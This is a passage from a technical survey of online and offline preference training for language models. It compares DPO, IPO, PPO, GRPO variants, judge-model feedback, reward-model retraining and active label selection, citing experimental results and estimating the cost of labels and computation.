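PPO and DPO differ in more than where their samples come from, so this comparison can't show that sampling caused the difference in results. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that PPO beat DPO on safety and code, but its comparison has the same limitation. DPO did poorly when its stored responses were unlike those of the starting model, and repeated rounds of DPO on newer samples did better. For the code tasks, the reward came from running test cases. Each test result is new information about whether a program works, so an online method that can run the tests has an advantage that no reward model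 fitted to stored labels could give it.

Swamy and colleagues avoided both problems by using DPO as the optimizer in both the online and offline arms. They trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,900 human comparisons. Their reward model started from the same weights as the policy. For the online arm, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with the reward model, and ran DPO on the top and bottom summaries. They sampled only once, at the start, so "online" here means a single round of fresh data. The online policy's win rate was still 10 to 12 percentage points higher than the offline policy's, as judged by GPT-4o on 600 prompts. Running a round of online DPO on a policy already trained with DPO also improved it, again without new labels.

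At $1.30 each, the 92,900 labels would cost about $121,000. The extra round generates up to 2.3 million samples and scores each one with the reward model. At the hosted prices used for the earlier budget, and assuming posts of 400 tokens, the sampling and scoring would cost about $110, not counting the computation for the updates. A developer who has already paid for the labels therefore has good reason to find out when the extra round works.

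### Five explanations and their tests

Sampling from the current model seems to help because a comparison is most useful when the policy is likely to write the two responses in it. Broader coverage could also explain the benefit, since an online run sees responses from a series of policies while a stored dataset never changes. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained offline on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, because the policy received the same updates. When they shuffled the pairs, the policy did little better than one trained on the original offline dataset, even though it saw the same prompts, responses and judgements as the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling did.

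Chatbot Arena was an exception, since training on the shuffled pairs came close to the online result, so coverage may have been enough there. But a developer has to do the online run first to get the shuffled dataset.

To test whether the stored responses were too poor, the researchers tried offline training on pairs in which the final online policy had written both responses and the gold model had chosen between them. Both the responses and the labels were better than those in the online arm. The trained policy still improved only slightly on the reference and ended far below the policy that had written its data. According to the theory behind IPO, it should have improved on that policy. Tang and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because it assumes the data-writing policy gives every possible response some probability. The loss also trains the policy only to favour one response over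 another, which has little effect on what the policy writes when it would write neither.

The next explanation is classification accuracy, but the policies that classified better did not write better responses. A policy trained with IPO can be used as a classifier by checking which of two responses has gained more probability relative to the reference. Separate preference models were better classifiers, with 70% to 90% accuracy on their training data, compared with a peak of about 70% for the offline policies. Among the offline runs, however, accuracy and win rate were barely correlated. The online policies wrote the best responses but classified the stored pairs with slightly less than 50% accuracy, which is no better than guessing, since each estimate used 256 pairs and so has a standard error of about 3 points.

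An offline policy trains on the same pairs throughout and can learn to tell them apart without becoming more likely to write the better responses. In these runs, the probability of the chosen responses fell in every arm and most sharply offline, so much of the offline policy's accuracy came from lowering the probability of the rejected responses even more. An online policy's training pairs keep changing, because as it shifts probability towards the better responses, it samples different ones to compare.

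To test whether the contrast between chosen and rejected responses caused the gap between online and offline training, the researchers replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the winner of each pair. Online training still did better, except on Chatbot Arena, where offline training did as well or slightly better. With this loss, however, training on the shuffled pairs matched the online result. Coverage could therefore explain the gap with the imitation loss, while with IPO the order of the data also mattered. Imitating a good response raises its probability whenever it appears in training. IPO can instead lower the probabilities of both responses, which does not improve the responses the policy writes now.

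Tang and colleagues scaled the policy up to 3 and then 11 billion parameters while keeping the same small preference model. The gap between online and ordinary offline training narrowed slowly, but on two of three tasks the gap between online training and training on shuffled pairs narrowed much faster. Larger policies apparently depend less on the order of the data and more on which responses it contains. Today's models are far larger, so the shuffling result may apply better to small networks than to current ones.

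Offline training did improve with data close to the reference policy, which is where training starts. Pairs with at least one response from the reference policy worked better than pairs from two later policies, even when those two policies differed widely in quality. The original dataset was hard to beat, probably because the reference policy had learned to imitate its responses and so wrote similar ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that sampling from the current policy is what matters.

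### What the sampling explanation leaves out

Swamy and colleagues object that this conclusion lacks a mechanism. A reward model fitted to the old labels judges the fresh samples, so it is unclear how its judgements could add information that the labels lack. In principle, a developer with a reward model and unlimited computation could work out the best policy without drawing any samples.

They consider several other mechanisms and find each insufficient. Poor control of the KL divergence, which Song and colleagues identified, surely contributes. But HyPO's penalty recovered only part of the gap, and the gap also appeared in the researchers' own experiments, which used the same form of regularization in both arms. Redundant samples might also make the optimization problem easier, much as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier. If that were the reason, more samples should have helped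 further, but the win rate hardly changed when the researchers nearly tripled the training set by sampling summaries for additional prompts.

Swamy and colleagues also asked whether reward models are better than policies at learning from a broad mix of responses. The human comparisons involve summaries from many different models, so they made a narrower set in which the reference policy wrote both summaries and GPT-4o picked the winner. On this set, a round of online training from the reference policy did no better than offline DPO, but a round starting from the finished DPO policy still brought a gain. They take that gain as evidence against the idea that online training helps because reward models handle varied responses better. For developers, the two results show that fresh samples added little when the stored ones already came from the same policy, but became useful again once DPO had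 changed the policy.

Reward models also generalize better than policies to unfamiliar responses, which is a last possible explanation. But Swamy and colleagues found that reward models were already more accurate on held-out pairs from the same source as the training data. Accuracy fell when the score had to be a sum of token log-probabilities, as it is for a policy, and fell further when the score was measured relative to a reference policy, as in DPO. The more accurate a scorer was on these held-out pairs, the better it chose among new responses. This leaves open why a network learns to score responses more easily when it does not also have to be a policy.

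### Checking is easier than writing

One proposed explanation is that good responses are often easier to recognize than to produce, a difference known as the generation-verification gap. In a maze, for example, a checker only has to see whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy has to know which way to turn in every cell. Comparisons between a few routes may be enough to teach the checker's rule without determining the right turn in most cells.

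Text has the same asymmetry, as Shi and colleagues argued, because a policy writes one token at a time. Suppose the score of a complete response is $r$, every response is equally likely under the reference policy, and $\beta = 1$. The ideal probability of a first token $a$ is then proportional to

$$\sum_{y \text{ beginning with } a} e^{r(x,y)}$$

Suppose ten responses begin with token A, one scoring 3 and the others 0, and ten begin with token B, all scoring 1. The exponentiated scores sum to 29.1 for A and 27.2 for B, so the policy should choose A 52% of the time. A reward model can score any one of these responses by reading it. The policy has to account for all twenty in the probability it gives the first token, before it has written anything, and then do the same for the next token. DPO's implied reward is computed from these token probabilities, so DPO still has to learn the harder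 task even if its policy is called a reward model.

Online training can do better than DPO with the same labels because it searches a smaller set of policies. Networks tend to find simple functions first, and a simple function takes fewer labels to learn. If the true reward is simple, training a reward model is therefore likely to find something close to it. Online training then searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO searches all policies, including many that fit the labels equally well but are best only for a complicated reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO would reach the same policy as online training if its search could be restricted in the same way and the restricted set contained the solution. They know of no practical way to restrict it except by training a reward model first.

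Some of the evidence comes from varying the reward model's size. In the summary task, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several samples almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one was no better. Judging a short summary evidently doesn't need a large network, but other tasks do. When Ivison and colleagues replaced a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback comparisons, PPO's accuracy on grade-school maths problems rose from 53% to 58%, though the average over all benchmarks rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. The larger model also had knowledge from its own pretraining that was in neither the labels nor the policy, so in this case the reward model did add information.

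### Removing the difference

If this account is right, the gap should vanish when checking a response is as hard as writing it. Swamy and colleagues first tested this with two-word summaries, limiting responses to 5 tokens instead of 53 and using GPT-4o to supply the comparisons. At that length, the policy's task is hardly more complex than the reward model's. A round of online training on top of the DPO policy raised the win rate by about one percentage point. This gain may be noise, because a win rate measured on 600 test prompts has a standard error of about 2 points per run.

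Their other test made summaries harder to check. They replaced human preference with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one human-written reference summary. To apply ROUGE-L exactly, a reward model would need the reference summary for every post, and a policy with access to those summaries could copy them. Online training did not improve the score. An extra pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy still had room to improve.

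Each test also changed something else. A handful of samples covers the plausible two-word summaries far better than the plausible full-length ones, so the coverage account would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the stored pairs came from the reference policy, which by itself can reduce the value of fresh samples. But a round on top of DPO still helped in the earlier test with pairs from that policy, and it did not help in the ROUGE-L test. The two results fit the generation-verification account better than any rival account, though both come from one family of small models on one task.

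The account also implies that the gap should close with enough labels, because the comparisons would eventually determine what the policy should do everywhere. But when Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller fractions of the 92,900 comparisons, the gap stayed at 10 to 12 points throughout. They conclude that determining the policy would take many more labels than the dataset has. So in this task, neither a small nor a fairly large M was a reason to skip the reward model.

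### A case in which online training gained nothing

Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) report the opposite result in *CROCO*. They trained EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, on its own responses. The model wrote 64 responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and a publicly available reward model scored them. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and the response with the score closest to two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one, because earlier work had found such pairs more useful than pairs with the worst response. Offline DPO on these pairs raised the average score on a set of Danish tasks by about 0.6 points, from a baseline of 65.0. Online DPO with the same reward model stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline and fluctuated more.

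Zhang and colleagues blame the reward model, which other developers had trained on English preferences. They think a policy that keeps training against live scores learns to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training scores responses only once, and the policy generated those responses before it had adapted to the biases. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by changing the reward model. The online arm also had only 16 samples per prompt, a quarter as many as the offline arm, which limits how much the chosen and rejected responses can differ. They tried one online method on one language and call the result suggestive.

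The Danish experiment conflicts with the other studies partly because they use "offline" and "online" differently. Its "offline" pairs were sampled from the policy about to be trained and scored by a reward model, which is nearly the same procedure that Swamy and colleagues called online. The experiment therefore compared one large round of fresh samples with continuous sampling in smaller groups, and the offline arm already had most of what makes online training work.

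DPO improved EuroLLM less when Zhang and colleagues trained it on responses from a different, 3-billion-parameter model than when they used its own. With joint training on seven languages, the average gain was 0.2 points with the other model's responses and 0.4 with EuroLLM's own. Both gains are small, and in Danish the other model's responses did better, at 1.7 points against 1.1. The other model is also weaker, so the smaller average gain may be due to the quality of its responses rather than to their coming from a different model.

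The studies support using fresh samples when the stored responses come from other models or from an outdated version of the policy. Pairs that the current policy has just written give most of the same benefit for one round. The benefit also depends on the task. A full summary is harder to write than to judge, and fresh samples gave no benefit in the two tests without that difference.

The benefit also depends on whether the reward model can accurately judge the current policy's responses. Tang and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate as the online policy moved away from the stored data. New prompts can cause the same problem. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO with a 13-billion-parameter UltraFeedback reward model, maths prompts produced a worse policy than the prompts the reward model was trained on. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from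 the maths benchmark's own training set, the policy's accuracy on the benchmark rose from 46% before training to 62%, without any labels on those prompts.

A developer can check the reward model's accuracy on the current policy's responses before paying for a long run. Three hundred human comparisons of those responses cost $390 at $1.30 each, and are enough to estimate an accuracy of around 70% to within about 3 points either way. If the reward model does little better than chance on them, millions of further queries to it will mostly train the policy on the reward model's mistakes.

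## How often samples, labels and the reward model need refreshing

A policy changes throughout training, but the stored responses were sampled from an earlier version of it, and the reward model was fitted to labels on those responses. The labels are still correct, but they compare answers the policy no longer gives.

Samples, labels and the reward model cost very different amounts to refresh. Suppose a developer wants a new pair of responses to each of 5,000 prompts. At the hosted prices used earlier, sampling the 10,000 responses costs 65 cents and scoring them with a reward model costs 50 cents. Comparing each pair with a judge model costs between 50 cents and $61, and paying people to compare them costs $6,500. Retraining a reward model takes little computation, but retraining it on the same labels gives much the same model, so a useful refresh needs new labels. Sampling also takes time,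 and if every response has to come from the newest weights, training has to pause while the policy generates them.

### Updating the sampling model every few steps

Lanchantin and colleagues measured how fresh the samples need to be. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on responses written by a separate copy of the model, which received the current weights after every $s$ updates. Fully online training has $s = 1$. In the offline runs they never updated the copy, so all the responses came from the starting model. They call the settings in between semi-online. Throughout, an answer-matching verifier judged the maths responses and a fixed 8-billion-parameter reward model judged the chat responses.

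The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of 500 maths problems, and scores on two chat tests, with GPT-4o judging the answers.

| Method | Sampling model updated | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| DPO | never (offline) | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| DPO | every 100 steps | 58.9 | unstable | unstable |
| DPO | every 10 steps | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
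| DPO | every 5 steps | – | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| DPO | every step (online) | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | every step (online) | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Training doesn't have to be fully online to get most of the gain. On Math500, updating the sampling model every 100 steps was enough. The refreshed runs differ by at most 1.7 points, which could easily be chance, since each score has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.3 points. On AlpacaEval, updating every 10 steps gave 21.7 of the 23.4 points by which online DPO beat offline DPO. The Arena-Hard results are less clear. Updating every 10 steps gave only 5 points of online DPO's 12-point lead, but with an older GPT-4 model as the judge, all three refreshed DPO runs scored within 1.3 points of each other.

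The offline runs already used pairs that the starting model had written, which Swamy and colleagues would count as a round of online training. The further gains therefore come from sampling again as the policy changes. One fresh round was not enough to get those gains here, though it helped considerably in the summary experiments.

On chat, updating the sampling model every 100 steps made training unstable. The chat runs used only 1,000 prompts, and a full pass took 32 steps, so the policy would have gone through every prompt about three times between updates. The reference policy can become outdated too. When the researchers left it fixed during online training on maths, responses were more likely to shorten abruptly, and the validation score fell when they did.

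### Sampling and learning at the same time

Once training can use slightly old samples, sampling and learning can run in parallel. Developers have good reason to put the two on separate processors. *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that, with a 7-billion-parameter model, a library built for generating text was 12 times faster at it than a popular training library. In synchronous training, however, each set of processors sits idle while the other works. Long answers make this worse because, as Lambert notes, a single slow response can delay the whole batch.

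In asynchronous training, the sampling processors generate the next batch with the weights they have, while the training processors train the model on the previous batch. Neither group waits for the other as long as they work at similar speeds. The drawback is that each update uses responses from a slightly older policy.

To find out how much delay is harmless, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter policy to summarize Reddit posts, using a larger reward model in place of people. They generated $N$ batches at once and then made $N$ updates, so a larger $N$ meant older samples. With PPO, the win rate was nearly the same at $N = 1$ and $N = 2$, then fell steadily as $N$ rose to 64. All the runs lay on roughly the same curve of win rate against KL divergence, which suggests that old samples slowed the policy's progress without worsening the trade-off between the two.

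Online DPO worked best with old samples. It was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$, which allowed only four refreshes in the 256 updates. Training the policy to imitate the better of two samples lost much more performance. The researchers suggest that online DPO tolerates old samples because it contrasts a better response with a worse one. Larger policies also tolerated more delay, and the 2.8-billion-parameter policy stayed close to its best result even at $N = 64$. A larger reward model reduced overoptimization but didn't make old samples less harmful.

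The researchers kept the delay in their asynchronous runs as short as they could. These runs matched the final performance of synchronous runs and were about 25% faster for summaries with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, 40% faster for a chatbot with 8 billion parameters, and 68% faster for grade-school maths with 1 billion.

### Delays of a thousand updates

GRPO developers commonly make about four updates per batch of samples. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) raised this to 1,024 in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, so over a run of 4,096 updates they refreshed the samples four times instead of 1,024.

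Plain GRPO does badly at this delay because, like PPO, it limits how far a token's probability can move before it stops adjusting it. Here, it stops raising the probability once it passes 1.2 times its value at sampling, and stops lowering it once it falls below 0.8 times that value. As the policy moves away from its old samples, more tokens reach these limits and contribute nothing, so learning levels off early. With the limits relaxed to 0 and 5, the policy learned quickly at first, but then training collapsed.

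Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to responses that had scored below their group's average. Suppose a wrong solution has 2,000 tokens, and training has made token 100 ten thousand times less probable than when the solution was written. The current policy would almost never reach token 101. But GRPO computes each token's ratio given the tokens before it, so it still makes sizeable updates on the remaining 1,900 tokens. Ignoring the tokens after the very improbable ones prevented the collapse, but ignoring only the improbable tokens themselves didn't. Their method, μ-GRPO, combines the relaxed limits with a rule that drops a below-average response entirely once any of its tokens has become this improbable.

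The table shows average accuracy on five maths tests, with the number of updates per refresh in brackets, and the total training time.

| Model | GRPO (4) | GRPO (1,024) | μ-GRPO (1,024) | Hours, GRPO (4) | Hours, μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 22.9 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 29.7 | 20.5 | 12.4 |
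| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 48.2 | 58.2 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 51.3 |

μ-GRPO did at least as well as ordinary GRPO on four of the five models and was 1.53 times as fast on average. The largest speed-up, 2.2 times, came on the one model that lost accuracy. On three of the others the accuracy gain is below one point, which could easily be noise, especially as the researchers picked each run's best checkpoint using the same five tests. Every run used the same number of samples, so μ-GRPO saves no queries. It saves time by switching between sampling and training less often, which also leaves more memory free for sampling.

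Refreshing the samples a few times was still useful. With 4,096 updates on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one round of samples gave an average of 45.7, two rounds gave 46.1, four gave 48.0 and eight gave 47.3. In an asynchronous version of the experiment, allowing a delay of up to 1,024 updates instead of 4 cut the training time from 22.3 to 17.4 hours and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 47.7 against 47.9. The share of time that the training processors spent waiting for samples fell from 24% to 0.6%.

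Without such corrections, the longest delay at which training stays stable depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models on maths with plain GRPO, refreshing the sampling model every 8, 16 or 32 updates. Runs were stable when the delay multiplied by the learning rate was at most $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ and collapsed when it was $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more, so doubling the delay roughly halved the safe learning rate. The exact limit must depend on the setup, because Tian and colleagues' plain GRPO levelled off without collapsing at a far longer delay.

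A lower learning rate can also merely postpone the collapse, so a short trial can make an unstable setting look safe. Among the Llama runs that failed, the number of updates before the collapse was inversely proportional to the learning rate, whatever the delay. The collapse came after 32 updates at a rate of $10^{-6}$ and after 320 at $10^{-7}$. With a refresh every 32 updates, a run at $10^{-7}$ improved at first and then collapsed, while one at $8 \times 10^{-8}$ was still stable after about 1,400 updates.

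*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the instability to the weights that correct for old samples. When the policy has moved, a few responses can get very large weights and dominate the update. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, measures this. It is 8 for eight responses with equal weights, but falls to 1.8 if one has a weight of 20 and the others a weight of 1. Huang and colleagues lower the learning rate when the effective sample size drops and choose the baseline that minimizes the noise. With these changes, training stayed stable on samples 128 steps old.

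Other methods avoid old samples or are designed to learn from them. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) describes a pipeline that overlaps sampling with training while using only samples from the current policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) reports that a method designed for old data equalled or beat GRPO on competition maths and code with fewer samples, because it could reuse them. Reusing samples matters most for tasks with long responses, where sampling takes up most of the training time.

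### Fresh comparisons from a judge model

A developer can also get new judgements throughout training from a judge model. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called online AI feedback. The current policy writes two responses to a prompt, the judge picks the better one, and a DPO update follows immediately. The judge compares each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for one position. The method doesn't need a reward model. However, the judge's choices count as queries unless the developer's goal is to satisfy the judge.

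Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2-XS, the smallest of three versions of a Google model, as the policy and used the largest version as the judge. They compared the trained policy with one trained by offline DPO on stored human comparisons. Human raters scored the responses from 1 to 5.

| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 64% | 29% | 8% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
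| Helpfulness | 59% | 21% | 20% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60% | 36% | 4% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

In a four-way comparison of summaries, raters preferred online DPO 58% of the time, offline DPO 7%, and policies trained with reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model 9% in total. The rest were ties. The model trained online wrote longer answers, but raters also preferred its answers to others of the same length.

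These results don't isolate the effect of fresh samples, because a model judged the online samples and people judged the offline ones. The researchers also varied the size of the training judge and had a separate model decide which summaries were better. Online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons when the training judge was large, 47% when it was medium-sized and 36% when it was the same size as the policy. So with a weak judge, fresh comparisons by a model were less useful than old comparisons by people.

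In another experiment, Guo and colleagues kept online DPO but replaced the live judge with a fixed reward model. The resulting policy won less than 30% of comparisons against the one trained with the judge. They suspect that the reward model became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from the reward model's training data. The reward model may also have been less accurate than the judge from the start.

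By their estimate, a visible change in behaviour took about 2,000 steps and 256,000 samples. With one comparison per prompt, human labels would cost about $333,000 at $1.30 each. A judge model at $0.10 to $2.00 per thousand judgements would cost between $51 and $1,024, including a second call for each comparison with the answers in reverse order. Changing what the judge looks for only takes a new prompt. Telling the judge to prefer "helpful and very short" answers cut their average length from about 120 tokens to 40, though the human-rated quality score fell from 4.08 to 3.26.

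*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that online AI feedback beat offline DPO, by 6 to 11 points on the same three tasks. But answers on the helpfulness task grew from 275 to 654 characters, and the judge model that rated them may have favoured length. The researchers then had the judge score each response instead of choosing between two. For all ten judge models they tested, the scores agreed with human preferences more often than the choices did. Their method trains the model to imitate sampled responses, giving more weight to those with higher scores. Its win rate on helpfulness was 92.7%, against 89.8% for online DPO, and its answers were only 362 characters long.

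Developers often train a policy to imitate one model's answers and then train it on feedback from a stronger model. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* attributes almost all of the improvement in the second stage to this difference in strength. That fits Guo and colleagues' results with smaller judges, and it suggests that part of the apparent benefit of fresh feedback comes from using a better judge.

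### Retraining the reward model

Fresh samples don't remove the biases of a fixed reward model. Lanchantin and colleagues ran online DPO on chat prompts alone, using a reward model that gave longer answers higher scores. The answers grew longer as a result, and accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4 to 35.0. Adding maths problems scored by a verifier raised it to 57.3 without lowering the AlpacaEval score. Where no verifier exists, the developer can buy labels on the policy's latest responses and retrain the reward model.

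Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the latest 410-million-parameter policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. The KL penalty was very weak, so the policy could move far enough to exploit the reward model's errors.

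After one round, the gold reward fell below zero beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats, even though the policy was still training to raise the reward model's score. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model kept a positive gold reward at the same KL divergence. This was true even when the researchers trained the reward model only on the latest 1,000 labels, so labels on recent responses helped without more training data.

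Pooling the labels from all four rounds worked better still, particularly between 50 and 200 nats. The pooled reward model had 4,000 labels instead of 1,000, so this advantage reflects quantity as well as freshness. Separating the two would have required a comparison with a reward model trained on 4,000 labels from the original policy. At $1.30 per comparison, each round would cost $1,300, and discarding the earlier labels would waste most of the money spent over the four rounds.

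Combining the old reward models worked less well than pooling the labels. Averaging their scores or their weights did no better than using the latest reward model alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, however, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score did almost as well as pooling the labels by the fourth round.

The starting policy also mattered, and the most reliable option was to return to the original model in every round and train it against the improved reward model. Continuing from the latest policy carried its faults forward. Its responses had already become less varied, which left less for further training to work with, and its average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of old and new weights allowed gradual recovery, except in the runs that had overoptimized most.

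The gains levelled off after about three rounds. As the reward model's scores get closer to the gold model's on the policy's responses, later rounds have fewer errors to correct. Pooling also increases the number of labels by a smaller proportion each time, since the second round doubles the total and the fourth adds only a third. Restarting the policy prevents damage from building up but discards the progress of earlier rounds. A small amount of overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method.

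Labels can also carry more information than a choice between two responses. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses a limited number of written expert reviews to guide a cheaper reward model during training. In one experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 was both the policy and the reward model, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for the expert, reviewing plans for alignment research experiments. The aim is to get results close to those of training directly on the expert's scores while consulting the expert far less often.

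### Using the reward model without new samples

If a developer can't sample repeatedly, a reward model can still improve training on stored pairs. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) proposes a method called DP3O, which fits a reward model to the stored labels and uses it to estimate the probability that people would prefer the chosen response in each pair. The policy then trains on a mixture of this estimate and the original label, which counts as 100%. For example, if the estimate is 70% and both are weighted equally, the target is 85%.

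Training DPO on a reward model's preference probabilities counters the overfitting that single labels can cause. With a target of 85%, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.73, whereas with a single label it keeps falling as the margin grows. The reward model can supply useful targets because it is less prone to memorizing noise. In a test with randomly flipped labels, a policy trained with DPO could memorize them all, but a reward model built on the same network could not.

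In a test with a 2.8-billion-parameter model and a gold reward model as the judge, the average win rate was 63.3% for DPO, 68.0% for DP3O, and 72.7% for three rounds of DPO on fresh samples. DP3O thus achieved half of the three rounds' improvement over DPO, and it took 1.55 hours, compared with 2.67 for the three rounds and 0.92 for DPO. Gains on larger models were modest. With Llama-3-8B, DP3O raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 18.2% to 19.3% and did not change the MT-Bench score.

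Fresh samples lost their advantage when the labels were unreliable. When the researchers reversed 30% of the labels, DP3O won 59.6% of comparisons on average, while the policy trained on three rounds of fresh samples won 54.4%. With 45% reversed, they won 39.9% and 11.3%. At that level, the policy trained on fresh samples beat its starting model in 24% of comparisons after one round, 19% after two and 17% after three, because each round trained it further on the reward model's mistakes.

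## Choosing which comparisons to pay for

A developer who buys labels during training can also choose which pairs to have labelled. Because a human label costs much more than sampling and scoring a response, it can be worth generating many candidates and sending only the most useful pair to a labeller.

A label adds little information when the reward model can already predict it. If one response is 99% certain to win, the label will almost always confirm the prediction. If two responses mean the same thing, labellers choose more or less at random, so the label is unpredictable but still adds almost no information. The useful pairs are those where people prefer one response and the existing labels don't show which.

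An ensemble of reward models can distinguish these cases. Suppose 100 reward models all fit the existing labels. For one pair, all of them give the first response a 50% chance of winning. For another, fifty give it 90% and fifty give it 10%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but a label on the first pair leaves all 100 models equally credible. If the first response wins in the second pair, the models that gave it 90% become nine times as credible as the rest. A label on the second pair provides 0.53 bits of information about which models are right.

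### Ten times fewer labels

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, applied this idea at Google DeepMind to a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. They used 200,000 training prompts on subjects from creative writing to maths, with one label per prompt, in batches of 64. The labels came from a simulated rater, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. The rater picked each winner at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so the worse response sometimes won. Its choices count as labels because the goal was to train a policy whose responses this rater prefers. They measured the average probability that the rater would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's on 1,000 held-out prompts.

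They compared four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Pair sent for labelling | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two responses from the starting policy | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two responses from the latest policy | From scratch on all labels so far, every 400 batches |
| Online | A random two of sixteen responses from the current policy | Small updates after every batch |
| Information-directed | The two of sixteen on which an ensemble disagrees most | Small updates after every batch |

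For each batch, the information-directed algorithm first samples sixteen responses to each prompt, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt. The reward model scores responses using small output networks, called heads, on top of a large shared network. The main head produces the score used to train the policy. Each of a hundred other heads produces its own score by adding the output of a trainable network to that of a network with fixed random weights. Training on labels makes these heads' scores more similar on familiar kinds of responses, while the fixed random networks keep the scores different on unfamiliar ones. Because the heads share the large network, they add less than 5% to its parameters.

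For every pair, each of the hundred heads gives a probability that the first response wins, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair whose probabilities have the highest variance. In the example above, the variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.16 for the second. For a real prompt about whether a comment on water-rich foods was positive or negative, the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral."

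After receiving the 64 choices, the algorithm updates the main head together with the large network, then updates each of the other heads separately. It trains the policy on the labelled pair and on the pair with the highest and lowest estimated scores. It then samples sixteen responses to each of 64 new prompts and trains the policy on their estimated scores alone, without new labels. In total, the algorithm samples 32 responses for each label.

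The policy update is a policy gradient with an unusual signal in place of the advantage:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

The first term is the reward model's estimate of the chance that response $y$ beats $y'$. The algorithm uses each pair in both orders, so without $\epsilon$ a response with a 60% chance gets a signal of +0.1 and the other gets −0.1. Online runs with this signal improved for a while and then collapsed. Stopping early or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave a worse policy. Adding a small positive constant $\epsilon$, called an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse without making the policy worse. If $\epsilon$ were 0.02, the signals would be +0.12 and −0.08, so the update would push the better response up harder than it pushed the other down. This may counteract the tendency of contrastive training to lower the probability of both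 responses, which also appeared with DPO and IPO.

The researchers also tried online training without a reward model, updating the policy directly from the rater's choices. Their best version improved somewhat on offline training but was not competitive with the online algorithm. Guo and colleagues had found that a live judge worked better than a fixed reward model, but here the reward model learned from every new batch of labels, so it could keep up as the policy changed.

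With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched offline training on 200,000. At $1.30 per label, 20,000 labels would cost $26,000, compared with $260,000 for 200,000. Sampling and scoring the 640,000 responses needed for 20,000 labels would add about $74 at the earlier hosted prices, not counting the computation for the updates.

This tenfold saving combines the effects of fresh samples, a continually updated reward model, the nudge and the choice of pairs. Comparison with the online algorithm, which sends a random pair, is the fairest test of selection alone. Asghari and colleagues report a large further gain from selection. The more elaborate heads don't explain it, since replacing the main head with a similarly elaborate one didn't help the other algorithms. The simulated rater makes the problem easier in one respect, because its choices follow the Bradley-Terry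 model exactly, unlike people's. The same rater also judged the final policies, so learning to exploit its biases would have made a policy look better.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

The paper also projects a thousandfold saving at a million labels. The researchers got this figure by fitting a curve to the win rate $w$ after $n$ labels, separately for offline and information-directed training:

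$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

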